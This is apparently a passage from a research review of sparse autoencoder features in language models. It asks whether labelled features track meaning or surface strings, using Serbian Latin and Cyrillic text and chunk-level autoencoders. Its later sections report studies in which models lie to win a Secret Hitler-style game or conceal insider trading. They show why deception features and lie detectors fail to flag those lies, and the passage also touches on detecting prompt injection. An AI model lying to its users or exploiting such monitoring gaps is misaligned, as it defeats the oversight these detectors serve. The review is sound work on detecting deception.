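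This deals with one weakness, but a component can affect the final answer while responding to a string, as Transluce's Bible-verse neurons may do when a model compares 9.8 with 9.11. To learn what activates the chosen components, a researcher would still have to test them on passages like the two about the bus and the sign.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The researchers selected features by total activation while a DeepSeek model solved mathematics problems, then suppressed the top three during the chain of thought. The model's mathematical formatting got worse each time, including the box it normally puts around a final answer. Suppressing one of the three also made the text longer and more repetitive. They conclude that reasoning and formatting are closely linked inside the model. But total activation favours features for common tokens,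 and in mathematical text many of those are formatting. Suppressing such a feature would damage the formatting even if the feature had nothing to do with reasoning. Comparing these features with equally active ones from text that involves no reasoning would help.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) interprets a similar feature more cautiously. The feature's top tokens include "think", "remember" and "must", but also ordinary function words, so the paper calls its interpretation "suggestive rather than definitive" and does not claim that the feature causes reasoning.

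## The same sentences in two alphabets

A paraphrase test works only if the paraphrase keeps the meaning, and at least one of the paraphrases Gemini wrote to test reasoning features did not. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one alphabet into the other. For example, "banka" and "банка" are the same word, meaning a bank. But a tokenizer splits them into different tokens, because even letters that look identical, such as the two versions of "a", have different character codes. A feature that follows a meaning should therefore activate on both spellings, while a feature that follows a string should activate on only one.

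### Three hundred sentences in four forms

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences from news, travel and instructional texts. Each appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian, usually by changing one to three words.

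Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active at the last token of each one. The SAEs, which have 16,384 features per layer, came from Google's public Gemma Scope 2 collection. To compare two texts, Karne used the Jaccard overlap of their sets of active features, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If one text activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another activates 3, 4 and 5, they share two features out of five, so the overlap is 0.4.

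The last column below converts each average into the number of features two texts would share if each had 20 active features. Karne counted active features in only one layer, where the number was close to 20.

| Pair of texts | What differs | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | alphabet | 0.73 | about 17 |
| English and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 | about 15 |
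| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | language | 0.50 | about 13 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | alphabet, language, wording | 0.39 | about 11 |
| English and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and meaning | 0.13 | about 5 |

Changing every letter of a Serbian sentence affected the active features less than rewording an English one did. The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases is better evidence that features follow meaning, since those texts have little in common except what they are about. This overlap averaged three times the baseline and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

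Overlap across the two alphabets also seems to grow with model size. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study with 30 sentences, found that overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in the one with 27 billion. Over the same range, overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. With overlaps of 0.50 and about 0.42, the smallest model's features barely distinguished the same sentence from an unrelated one.

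The two versions of a sentence also differ in token count, averaging 45 in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin. Karne found a correlation of only −0.17 between the size of this gap and the overlap, so the gap accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

These results don't show how many features follow single words, because Karne recorded activations only at the last token. The sentences quoted in the study end in full stops, where a feature that responds only to "banka" would be inactive. Features still active at a full stop are more likely to concern the sentence as a whole. So the dictionary could contain thousands of token features and still produce an overlap of 0.73.

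### Labels that fail in Serbian

Karne then tested individual labels in four of the model's 62 layers.

1. For each sentence, Karne kept the features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase.
2. Karne took each feature's label from Neuronpedia, where Claude Sonnet had written it from top-activating examples.
3. A language model discarded labels that described spelling, formatting or a particular language, leaving those that named a subject or meaning.
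4. A feature counted as missing another version of the sentence if it was silent at that version's last token.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

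In layer 53, features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as English paraphrases. They missed the Cyrillic versions of the Serbian sentences more often than the Latin ones, although both have the same words in the same order. With labels written by Gemini, the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses was almost the same, at 1.36.

A layer 40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some features fail in Latin instead. A layer 16 feature labelled "Banking and financial institutions" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of a sentence that mentions the only bank in a group of islands, but not on the Serbian Latin version. The feature can't be responding only to the English token " bank", since it was active on both Cyrillic versions.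 But someone relying on the label would expect it to respond to "banka" too.

Some misses occur on sentences that don't contain the labelled meaning. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was counted as missing the Serbian version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. If the label is taken literally, the feature should not have activated on that sentence in either language, but it did in English.

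The hand check covered only misses, so it doesn't give a corrected miss rate. If the concept were absent equally often when the feature responded, the miss rate would stay the same. If 90% of the sentences that activated the features contained the concept, the Cyrillic miss rate in layer 53 would fall from 34.6% to about 25%.

### Why the two alphabets make a fairer comparison

Karne treats the gaps between Serbian and the other languages as upper bounds because the first step selected only features that had already responded to the English original. The English paraphrase has the same meaning in the same language, and Claude was instructed to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, so a feature that responded partly to one of those strings would usually pass the English test. The Russian original has a similar advantage, because the features had already responded to its paraphrase.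 Selecting features on Serbian sentences and testing them on English ones would show how much of the fourfold difference comes from this procedure.

Neither Serbian version had that advantage, because one of the selection texts was in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic. If anything, Russian should have helped Serbian Cyrillic, since the two languages have many similar words. The ratio of 1.35 is therefore easier to interpret than the fourfold difference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.23 to 1.48, and Cyrillic did worse in every group of topics that Karne examined.

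Tokenization could still contribute to that ratio. Karne compared token counts with the overlap of whole feature sets, but not with the misses of individual features. Serbian Cyrillic uses about 15% more tokens than Serbian Latin for the same words. Token counts also don't measure how familiar the fragments are to the model.

The test also counts a weak response as no response, because the JumpReLU in these SAEs sets any feature below its threshold to zero. In layer 31, the median activation of an active feature was 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop would zero out about half of them. Some misses may come from features that still respond to the meaning in Serbian, but less strongly.

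### A bridge, a pair of eyes and a plural

Other studies have found features that respond to the same thing in very different forms. The best-known is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it with an SAE of about 34 million features. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The feature had the highest average activation of all features on every example. It also responded to images of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. A list of the bridge's names in different languages could explain the response to the translated sentences, but not the response to images.

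This was a favourable case, because Templeton and colleagues chose features that were easy to interpret. They also found misses harder to measure than false positives, partly because generating text about a concept in an unbiased way is difficult.

An "eyes" feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 passed a more demanding test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that it responded to prose about eyes in several languages, to the "@" signs that form the eyes of a face made of typed characters, and to the circles that form them in drawing code. It did not respond to an "@" by itself, or to the same circles when the researchers moved them ahead of the code for the face. So the feature responds to different strings with one meaning, and its response to the same string depends on context. However, an "eyes" feature in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also responded to the ears and nose in a drawing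 of a dog. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and similar grammatical properties in 23 languages. For each property and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and picked the 32 SAE features that most influenced its output. Up to half of the features for the same property were shared between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

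Brinkmann and colleagues then switched off every feature that was influential in at least two languages, and the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. Languages mark plurals in many different ways, so a feature for one ending could not have this effect. This result is mainly about the probes, but the researchers also used the shared features to change number, gender and tense in the model's translations.

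### Losing features without changing the alphabet

Features can also stop firing on a word when neither the word nor the alphabet changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) recorded which features were active on a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel", first without adjectives and then with up to five compatible ones, such as "yellow". Although the noun still named the same kind of object, it typically lost between 20% and 60% of its original features. The losses grew as the number of adjectives increased.

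The noun's own tokens don't change in this test, so the lost features were not following those tokens regardless of context. But many of them weren't reliable features for shovels either. A miss rate of 35% in Serbian Cyrillic is less surprising when one or more harmless adjectives can silence a similar share of an English noun's features. (The two percentages measure different things, since Karne tested only features that had already responded in two languages.)

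Feature absorption probably isn't the main cause, because the losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it. About 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had values near zero on the noun, so the adjective had not pushed them strongly in the opposite direction. These near-zero values resemble the weak responses that may explain some of the Serbian misses.

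### Hindi in Latin letters

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion to Karne's. They converted text in Hindi and other languages into Latin letters and looked for neurons and SAE features associated with each version. The overlap between the two sets was usually below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set.

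The difference comes mostly from which neurons and features they selected. They measured how often each one was active in each language and kept those with low entropy, meaning activity concentrated in one or a few languages. A feature that responds to marriage in English, Serbian and Hindi has high entropy, so this method excludes it. The remaining features distinguish Hindi from other languages, and the Hindi script is an obvious cue for that. The paper shows that language-specific features often depend on script, but it doesn't test features that respond to a subject such as marriage.

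Karne points out that converting Hindi into Latin letters changes the script but also makes the text less natural, whereas people write Serbian in both of its alphabets.

Other work suggests that models connect the two spellings of a word, even if many of their features respond to only one. *RomanLens* (2025) reports that when models were about to write words in non-Latin scripts, Latin-letter versions of those words appeared in the last six or seven layers, though not for Chinese.

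### Rare text or unfamiliar strings

Karne favours rarity as the explanation for the Serbian misses. English accounts for roughly 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate puts Serbian usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the text gets rarer, from English to Russian to Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic. But there are only four data points, and the selection procedure also favoured English and Russian.

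Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence. With Gemini's labels, about 85% of the way through each model, the average Serbian miss rate was 54% in the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 33% in the 12-billion one and 26% in the 27-billion one. The rate for English paraphrases stayed between 6% and 10%. All the models were given the same strings, so the smaller models' extra misses probably reflect how little they had learned about Serbian. Similarly, *One Script Instead of Hundreds* (2026) reports that models trained from the start on romanized text performed only 0.5% to 1.3% worse on average than models trained on the original scripts. An alphabet seems to cause little trouble when a model has seen enough text in it.

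The rarity explanation is compatible with string dependence, however. A banking feature might respond to "bank" in English, "банк" in Russian and many related words, but not to everything that means a bank. More Serbian text would then reduce the misses by adding "banka" to the list. The feature would still depend on strings, but on so many that ordinary tests would rarely reveal the dependence. Responses to images of the bridge and drawings of eyes are hard to explain this way, but Karne's features have not passed a comparable test.

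Misses increase with depth, which fits string dependence on the output side. Later layers prepare the next token, and that token differs between the two alphabets. A feature in layer 53 may be labelled for the subject of its top-activating examples while it mainly promotes certain words. Such a feature would be less useful in a Cyrillic sentence, which continues with different tokens. Karne mentions a related possibility, that deeper layers specialise in the forms of a language the model has seen most often, but has not tested it.

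The SAE could be at fault too, even if the language model understands the sentence. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they trained these SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training text, so Serbian Cyrillic was probably rare for both. Templeton and colleagues found that their SAEs almost always had a separate feature for each common chemical element but not for rarely mentioned ones, although a model can know about something the SAE has no feature for. But Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on English and still found features that worked across many languages, so an SAE doesn't always need much text in a language.

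To help locate the problem, a researcher could train a probe to recognise sentences about banking from the model's states in English and Russian, then apply it to the Serbian sentences that the banking feature missed. If the probe recognised them, the model would have the information in a form that the feature does not detect. The researcher could then continue training the SAE on Serbian text while leaving the language model unchanged. If the feature then missed fewer Serbian sentences, the SAE's original training would be at least partly responsible for the misses.

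## Autoencoders trained on more than one token

Training an SAE on more Serbian text would not change its loss function. Several groups have changed that function instead, because they think it favours features for wording over features for meaning.

An ordinary SAE reconstructs the state at each token position separately, using a limited number of active features. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about how plants turn sunlight into energy. A feature for plant biology could stay active through the whole sentence, while one for plural nouns would be active only on "plants". But the training loss does not reward features for staying active across tokens. At any position where the details of the current token make up more of the state than the sentence's subject does, the SAE gets a lower loss by using its few active features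 for those details. Bhalla and colleagues list 58 features in one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that are active specifically on the word "the".

The states do contain longer-lasting information. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (*Priors in Time*, 2025) found that the states at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's state. Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup table deals with the imbalance by supplying the typical part of each token's state separately. Other designs reward an SAE for encoding information that several tokens share.

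### Agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE reserves the first fifth of its dictionary for high-level features. Its loss has three parts.

1. The high-level features have to rebuild the state as well as they can by themselves.
2. The whole dictionary has to rebuild it too, so the other features learn to supply what the high-level ones leave out. (Matryoshka SAEs work the same way.)
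3. The high-level activations at a token have to resemble those at the previous token more than those at tokens from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the SAE could satisfy this part with features that are always active.

The researchers trained these SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, then ran exam questions through them. They used a simple classifier to predict the subject of the exam, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech from the features at that token. Temporal SAEs beat BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the subject and the question, and did about as well on the part of speech. Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance in Gemma's states, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. They also did better in steering tests with 30 features, where strong steering with the other SAEs often made the model repeat one token.

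Features that agree across neighbouring tokens don't necessarily capture meaning, because language, layout and an author's style also last from one token to the next. In one variant, the researchers compared each token with a random one up to 24 positions back, instead of always using the previous token. Accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 11 points, but accuracy at identifying its subject fell by 2 points. The longer range apparently helped the features identify the text more than its topic.

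In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same two models and got the intended pattern in only one. The table shows how sharply activations change between neighbouring tokens, so lower numbers mean smoother features.

| Model | Trained by | High-level features | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
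| Pythia 160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Luo and colleagues' own design lets training decide how long each feature lasts. At token t, a feature contributes

hₜ = m·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − m)·aₜ

where aₜ is its new activation and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of its previous value it keeps. Most features learned a low m, and these often responded to letters or parts of words. The slowest 1% followed broad subjects, and a classifier that used them could identify the subject of a text almost as well as one whose features the researchers had picked with the answers. Yet on Gemma the labels of these slow features scored only 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half. Heap and colleagues had seen the same tendency for token-like features to get the best label scores.

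### Rebuilding a passage or predicting its neighbour

A larger change is to stop encoding single tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the states over each turn of a chat and trained an SAE on the averages.

Averaging the states in a passage shrinks whatever changes from token to token. Suppose each of n states has a shared part of length 1 and a token-specific part of length 4, and the token-specific parts are at right angles to each other. In the average, the shared part still has length 1, but the token-specific parts together have length 4/√n, which is 0.5 for 64 tokens.

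In one example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Their SAE had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the active features in an SAE trained on single tokens were only for digits and arithmetic. The label could still be too specific. If the feature is also active when the chatbot correctly answers 88, it follows the puzzle and not the mistake.

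*Beyond Token Scale* extends averaging to ordinary text. The researchers took pairs of neighbouring passages, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and ran the two through the language model separately, so that the states for one contained nothing from the other. Let p and q be the average states of the two passages, and R(p) what the SAE produces when it receives p. The first design, Mean-Chunk, rebuilds the passage it receives, and the second, Cross-Chunk, predicts the neighbour:

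Mean-Chunk loss = ‖R(p) − p‖²

Cross-Chunk loss = ½‖R(p) − q‖² + ½‖R(q) − p‖²

Both also include a term that revives inactive features. A design called Joint-Chunk uses the whole dictionary to reconstruct a passage and half the dictionary to predict the neighbouring passage.

To see why prediction should favour shared content, write p = s + a and q = s + b, where s is what the passages have in common, and a and b are unrelated details that average out to zero. Suppose the SAE produces s + ca, so that c is the share of the first passage's details that it keeps. The average errors are

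Rebuilding p: (1 − c)²‖a‖²

Predicting q: c²‖a‖² + ‖b‖²

The first is smallest at c = 1, so keeping the details helps Mean-Chunk, while the second is smallest at c = 0, so dropping them helps Cross-Chunk.

But s may reflect names, formatting or repeated words rather than meaning, since these also carry over from one passage to the next. A network with no sparsity limit could predict 68% of the variance in the neighbour's average state. The passages therefore share a lot, but this figure doesn't show how much of that is subject matter.

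### A blinded census of features

The researchers compared their three designs with a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE. All five had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens. The comparison covers only layer 21 of one model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged 1,000 randomly chosen features from each SAE. It judged each feature from ten strongly activating passages, with no information about which SAE the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if a shared concept, and not just a surface rule, explained at least six of the ten passages.

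| SAE | Features that passed |
|---|---|
| Temporal | 16.8% |
| BatchTopK | 17.2% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 29.5% to 34.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% |

Sampling error is about three points, so chance can't explain the gap between Mean-Chunk and BatchTopK. The Temporal SAE did no better than BatchTopK, although its loss is supposed to favour meaning.

About 65% of Mean-Chunk's features still failed. The failures include features with no clear pattern, so part of the improvement could come from having fewer of those. Also, when the ten passages share both a word and a subject, they don't give the judge or the labelling model enough evidence to determine which one the feature follows.

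The paper also scores how well labels predict activation, but that comparison favours its own designs. The prompt instructed the labelling model to describe a topic, style or purpose and not to search for a trigger token. This rules out labels like "the token ' bank'", which would be correct for many features of a token-level SAE.

### Backtracking without the cue words

A more demanding test covered five kinds of reasoning, including planning, backtracking and explaining a cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of each kind. The researchers used 400 of them to choose one feature per SAE for each kind of reasoning, and set its threshold so that it responded to at most 5% of ordinary documents. For each of the other 100 passages, DeepSeek wrote two new ones:

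- a cue-free passage, with the same kind of reasoning but none of the words that usually accompany it, such as "wait"
- a cue-only passage, with such words and the same topic but without the reasoning

Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature responded to 66% of the cue-free passages, while those of BatchTopK and Temporal responded to under 5%.

The paper reports that Mean-Chunk's features also rejected cue-only passages. For some of the other SAEs, its combined score shows how the two tests compare. If F is the response rate on cue-free passages and C the rate on cue-only passages, averaged over the five kinds of reasoning, then

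score = (F + 1 − C) / 2

A feature that never responds or always responds scores 50%. The last column below follows from the scores, since F − C = 2 × score − 1.

| SAE | Score | F − C |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48 points |
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −7 points |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2% to 64.0% | +18 to +28 points |

The Temporal SAE's features responded far more often to the words without the reasoning than to the reasoning without the words. Joint-Chunk's features responded more often to the reasoning, but the gap of 18 to 28 points is modest for features meant to detect it.

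The test was also harder for the token-level SAEs. DeepSeek was told to include words that activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features in every cue-only passage, and to leave them out of the cue-free ones. No passages were designed this way around the words that activate the chunk-level features. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature might respond to a broad set of words about obstacles and changed plans, such as "blocked", "closed" and "returned", and a cue-free passage could contain many of them.

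Some of the difference comes from the scoring rather than the training. A token-level feature counted as responding if it passed its threshold at any single token. When the researchers pooled BatchTopK's activations over blocks of 128 tokens and reset the thresholds, the share of cue-only passages that its backtracking feature correctly did not respond to rose by 24 percentage points. The share of original passages it missed also rose, by 31 points.

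### What an average leaves out

The Temporal SAE detected reasoning best on the original passages, which still contained the cue words. Token-level SAEs also did better on some measures of how well features group scientific papers by field. Temporal separated the fields most clearly overall, and the token-level SAEs did best on economics and mathematics papers. Mean-Chunk, which did very well in the census, was slightly worse than BatchTopK on all three grouping measures.

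Cross-Chunk led on the other two, and its best result was in retrieval. The task was to match a passage with another from the same document, chosen from 749 candidates, when the two had few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. This is good evidence that its features capture more than wording, though passages from one document can also share a style.

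Der and colleagues found a similar trade-off in chats. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the labels of a turn's active features and asked it to pick out that turn from ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with labels from a token-level SAE and 73.9% with labels from the averaged one. But when asked which list described the turn more completely, it chose the averaged SAE's list 79.7% of the time. That preference depends on how the researchers ran the judge. In a separate check, it fell from 74.8% to 50.6% when they supplied the start of Sonnet's answer. This suggests caution about the census too, since it relies on one judge model.

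An average also can't show where in a passage something happened, and it nearly removes brief events. A component present at only one of 512 tokens has 1/512 of its original length in the average.

Luo and colleagues' work on prompt injection shows why both timescales can be useful. In prompt injection, a web page or email contains malicious instructions for an AI agent. Fast features and ordinary SAEs detected these instructions best at the end of the text containing them. Over the next 350 tokens their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

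### Fewer string-driven features, but not none

The census suggests that averaging makes string-driven features rarer, but none of these designs prevents an SAE from learning them. Bhalla and colleagues used a Temporal SAE to compare the answers people chose with those they rejected in a safety dataset. The 15 features that differed most included one labelled "crime and malicious activities" and another labelled "the word the". Another feature in their Temporal SAE for Gemma has the label "words related to Colorado or colon". Its number, 2322, places it in the 20% of the dictionary reserved for high-level features, but the most obvious link between the two words is their first four letters.

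Averaging weakens a token's contribution much less if the passage repeats the token. In the 64-token example, a word that occurs once adds a component of length 4/64, or about 0.06, to the average. A word that occurs eight times adds 0.5, half as much as everything the tokens share. Keeping such a word also helps Cross-Chunk, because the next passage of a report on banking will probably repeat "bank" too. A passage-level feature labelled "financial institutions" could therefore still follow the string "bank" and respond to a fishing story that mentions the river bank often enough.

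## Deception features and other labels used in safety claims

A wrong "deception" label can matter much more than a wrong "financial institutions" label on a feature that follows the word "bank". Developers cite deception features when they assess whether a model is safe, whereas the "bank" mistake rarely matters outside research. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked features with deception-related labels against actual lies in *The Secret Agenda*.

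### A game that rewards lying

They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. The prompt instructs the model to play ruthlessly as the Fascist Leader and includes an invented record of the first five rounds. In the sixth, two other players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon a liar. The model wins if the others elect it, so its best move is to say it is a Liberal.

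All 38 models lied at least once, but that is a low threshold, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 lied in two of ten games, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 56%. The researchers had no computing budget and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They also acknowledge that ordering models to win can't show how often they lie unprompted. However, a test of deception features requires only that the lies be real.

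The team then looked at Google's public SAE features for Gemma 2. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. They were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study, in which an AI stock trader hides its use of insider information. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. An appendix describes two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search that found them. The paper gives no activation rates and no comparison with games in which the model told the truth.

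### Why a deception feature might stay silent

The features may follow words about deception. "I am a Liberal" contains no such word, so a feature for "deception" or "lying" that follows those words would not activate on it. The prompt does contain them, since it describes a game of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and one player points out that lying is illegal. If the features were inactive there too, they don't follow those words, but the team doesn't report which tokens it recorded. The secrecy feature may also have responded to wording. The prompt mentions secret loyalties and hidden roles, and one of Gemma's lies includes a promise to resist "any hidden agendas".

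Another possibility is that the features represent deception as a topic. The label "deception and betrayal" is accurate for a feature that is active on spy novels and fraud trials, and the feature may respond to that meaning in any wording. But a model that tells a lie isn't writing about lying, so an accurately labeled feature could still be useless for detecting lies.

Feature absorption could also explain why a general deception feature stays inactive when the model lies in a game, if a more specific feature, perhaps for bluffing in games, activates instead. Or the SAE may have no feature for lying, even though the model represents it. The model might also represent a false claim in a game as ordinary play, unlike a lie to a customer.

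DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test whether the features depend on strings. Matched texts could separate several of these explanations.

| Text | Feature for words about deception | Feature for deception as a topic | Feature for the model's own lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ship reached Deception Island on Tuesday." | active | silent | silent |
| A story about a man who sells a bridge he doesn't own, with no word for lying | silent | active | silent |
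| The model is a Slug and says "I am a Snail" | silent | silent | active |
| The model is a Snail and says "I am a Snail" | silent | silent | silent |

The last two rows use a variant of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. If no deception feature separates these two rows but some other feature does, absorption becomes a more likely explanation. If no feature separates them but a simple classifier trained on the model's raw states does, the problem is probably in the SAE.

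The two rows still differ in one word, the role in the prompt. To remove the effect of single words, a researcher can use all four combinations of role and claim. With a(role, claim) for the feature's activation at the end of the claim, the effect of lying is

½[a(Slug, "Snail") + a(Snail, "Slug") − a(Snail, "Snail") − a(Slug, "Slug")]

Each role and each claim appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero if the activation is just one amount for the role plus another for the claim. A feature that responds to repeated words could still make the result nonzero, because an honest player repeats the word that the prompt used for its role. Describing the role in other words, such as "you carry a shell", would avoid the repetition.

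### Turning more than 100 features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to prevent lies by steering. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, with an SAE from Goodfire whose feature controls run from −1 (full suppression) to +1. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment, but the model, playing the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. It did so whether they set the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to −1 or +1. By contrast, when they turned down a feature for bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

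The contrast between bananas and lying is less informative than it looks. A feature can stop a model from mentioning bananas just by making a few tokens less likely. That would not stop it from lying, because "I am a Snail" is a lie for one player and the truth for another. Stopping mentions of bananas therefore shows that the controls work, but not that they work on meanings.

The appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. Raising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. That label may describe what activates the feature, but nobody searching for honesty features would have picked it.

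In the same study, the researchers had more success when they ignored labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared average feature activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups separated fairly clearly, but the features with the largest differences had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". The researchers had built the prompts from different combinations of phrases, so these features may have separated the prompts by wording.

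### Secret keys and transcoders

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports much better control. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so researchers can trace how features in one layer influence features in the next. Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, a random key and an instruction to keep it hidden, then asked for the key. They counted a refusal to reveal it as deception.

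The researchers started from prompt words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" and traced the connections from those tokens to the output. Among the features linked to negation, concealment and secrecy, they kept the 112 that could reverse the model's behaviour. Steering against the ten most common made the model reveal the key in every case where it had previously withheld it. Steering against only two of the ten, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the same effect, while other pairs from the ten worked in an average of 45.8% of those cases.

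This result would look the same if the features followed the word "hidden". Steering against them would then weaken the instruction to keep the key secret, and without that instruction the model has no reason to withhold it. The definition is also a problem, because keeping a password secret on request is closer to obedience than to deception. Steering towards the features should have made the model more secretive, but it revealed the key in half of the cases where it had previously kept it secret. This suggests that part of the effect is general disruption.

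The strength of the steering may be one reason. Lim and colleagues added or subtracted five times each feature's activation x, which gives 6x or −4x, so "negative" steering does much more than switch a feature off.

Researchers could test the string explanation with new prompts, including some that express a need for secrecy without any of the seed words, such as "Only Maria may learn this word", and others that contain a seed word but have no such need, such as "the hidden word in today's puzzle".

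### Detectors that don't need labels

Researchers can also ignore feature labels and train a classifier on all the features at once. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained classifiers on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive chat and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows AUROC for a simple classifier on Gemma 2 27B, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives a rough ceiling from a classifier trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using the model's states after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

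| Lie | Raw states | SAE features | Ceiling, raw states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending, for example, to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The SAE gave no clear advantage. On the last kind of lie, both classifiers did worse than chance, so they tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive. The classifiers didn't use feature labels, so better labels wouldn't fix this. Moustafa and colleagues point to the difference between their training chats and the test prompts. A detector would fail in this way if it had learned either the wording of one kind of lie or a narrow meaning.

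SAE-based detectors have done better on other tasks. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) reviews mixed results, including a personal-data detector used by Rakuten that transferred to real traffic better than other methods. Unlike many lies, however, personal data such as phone numbers and addresses has recognisable forms.

### What steering can show about a label

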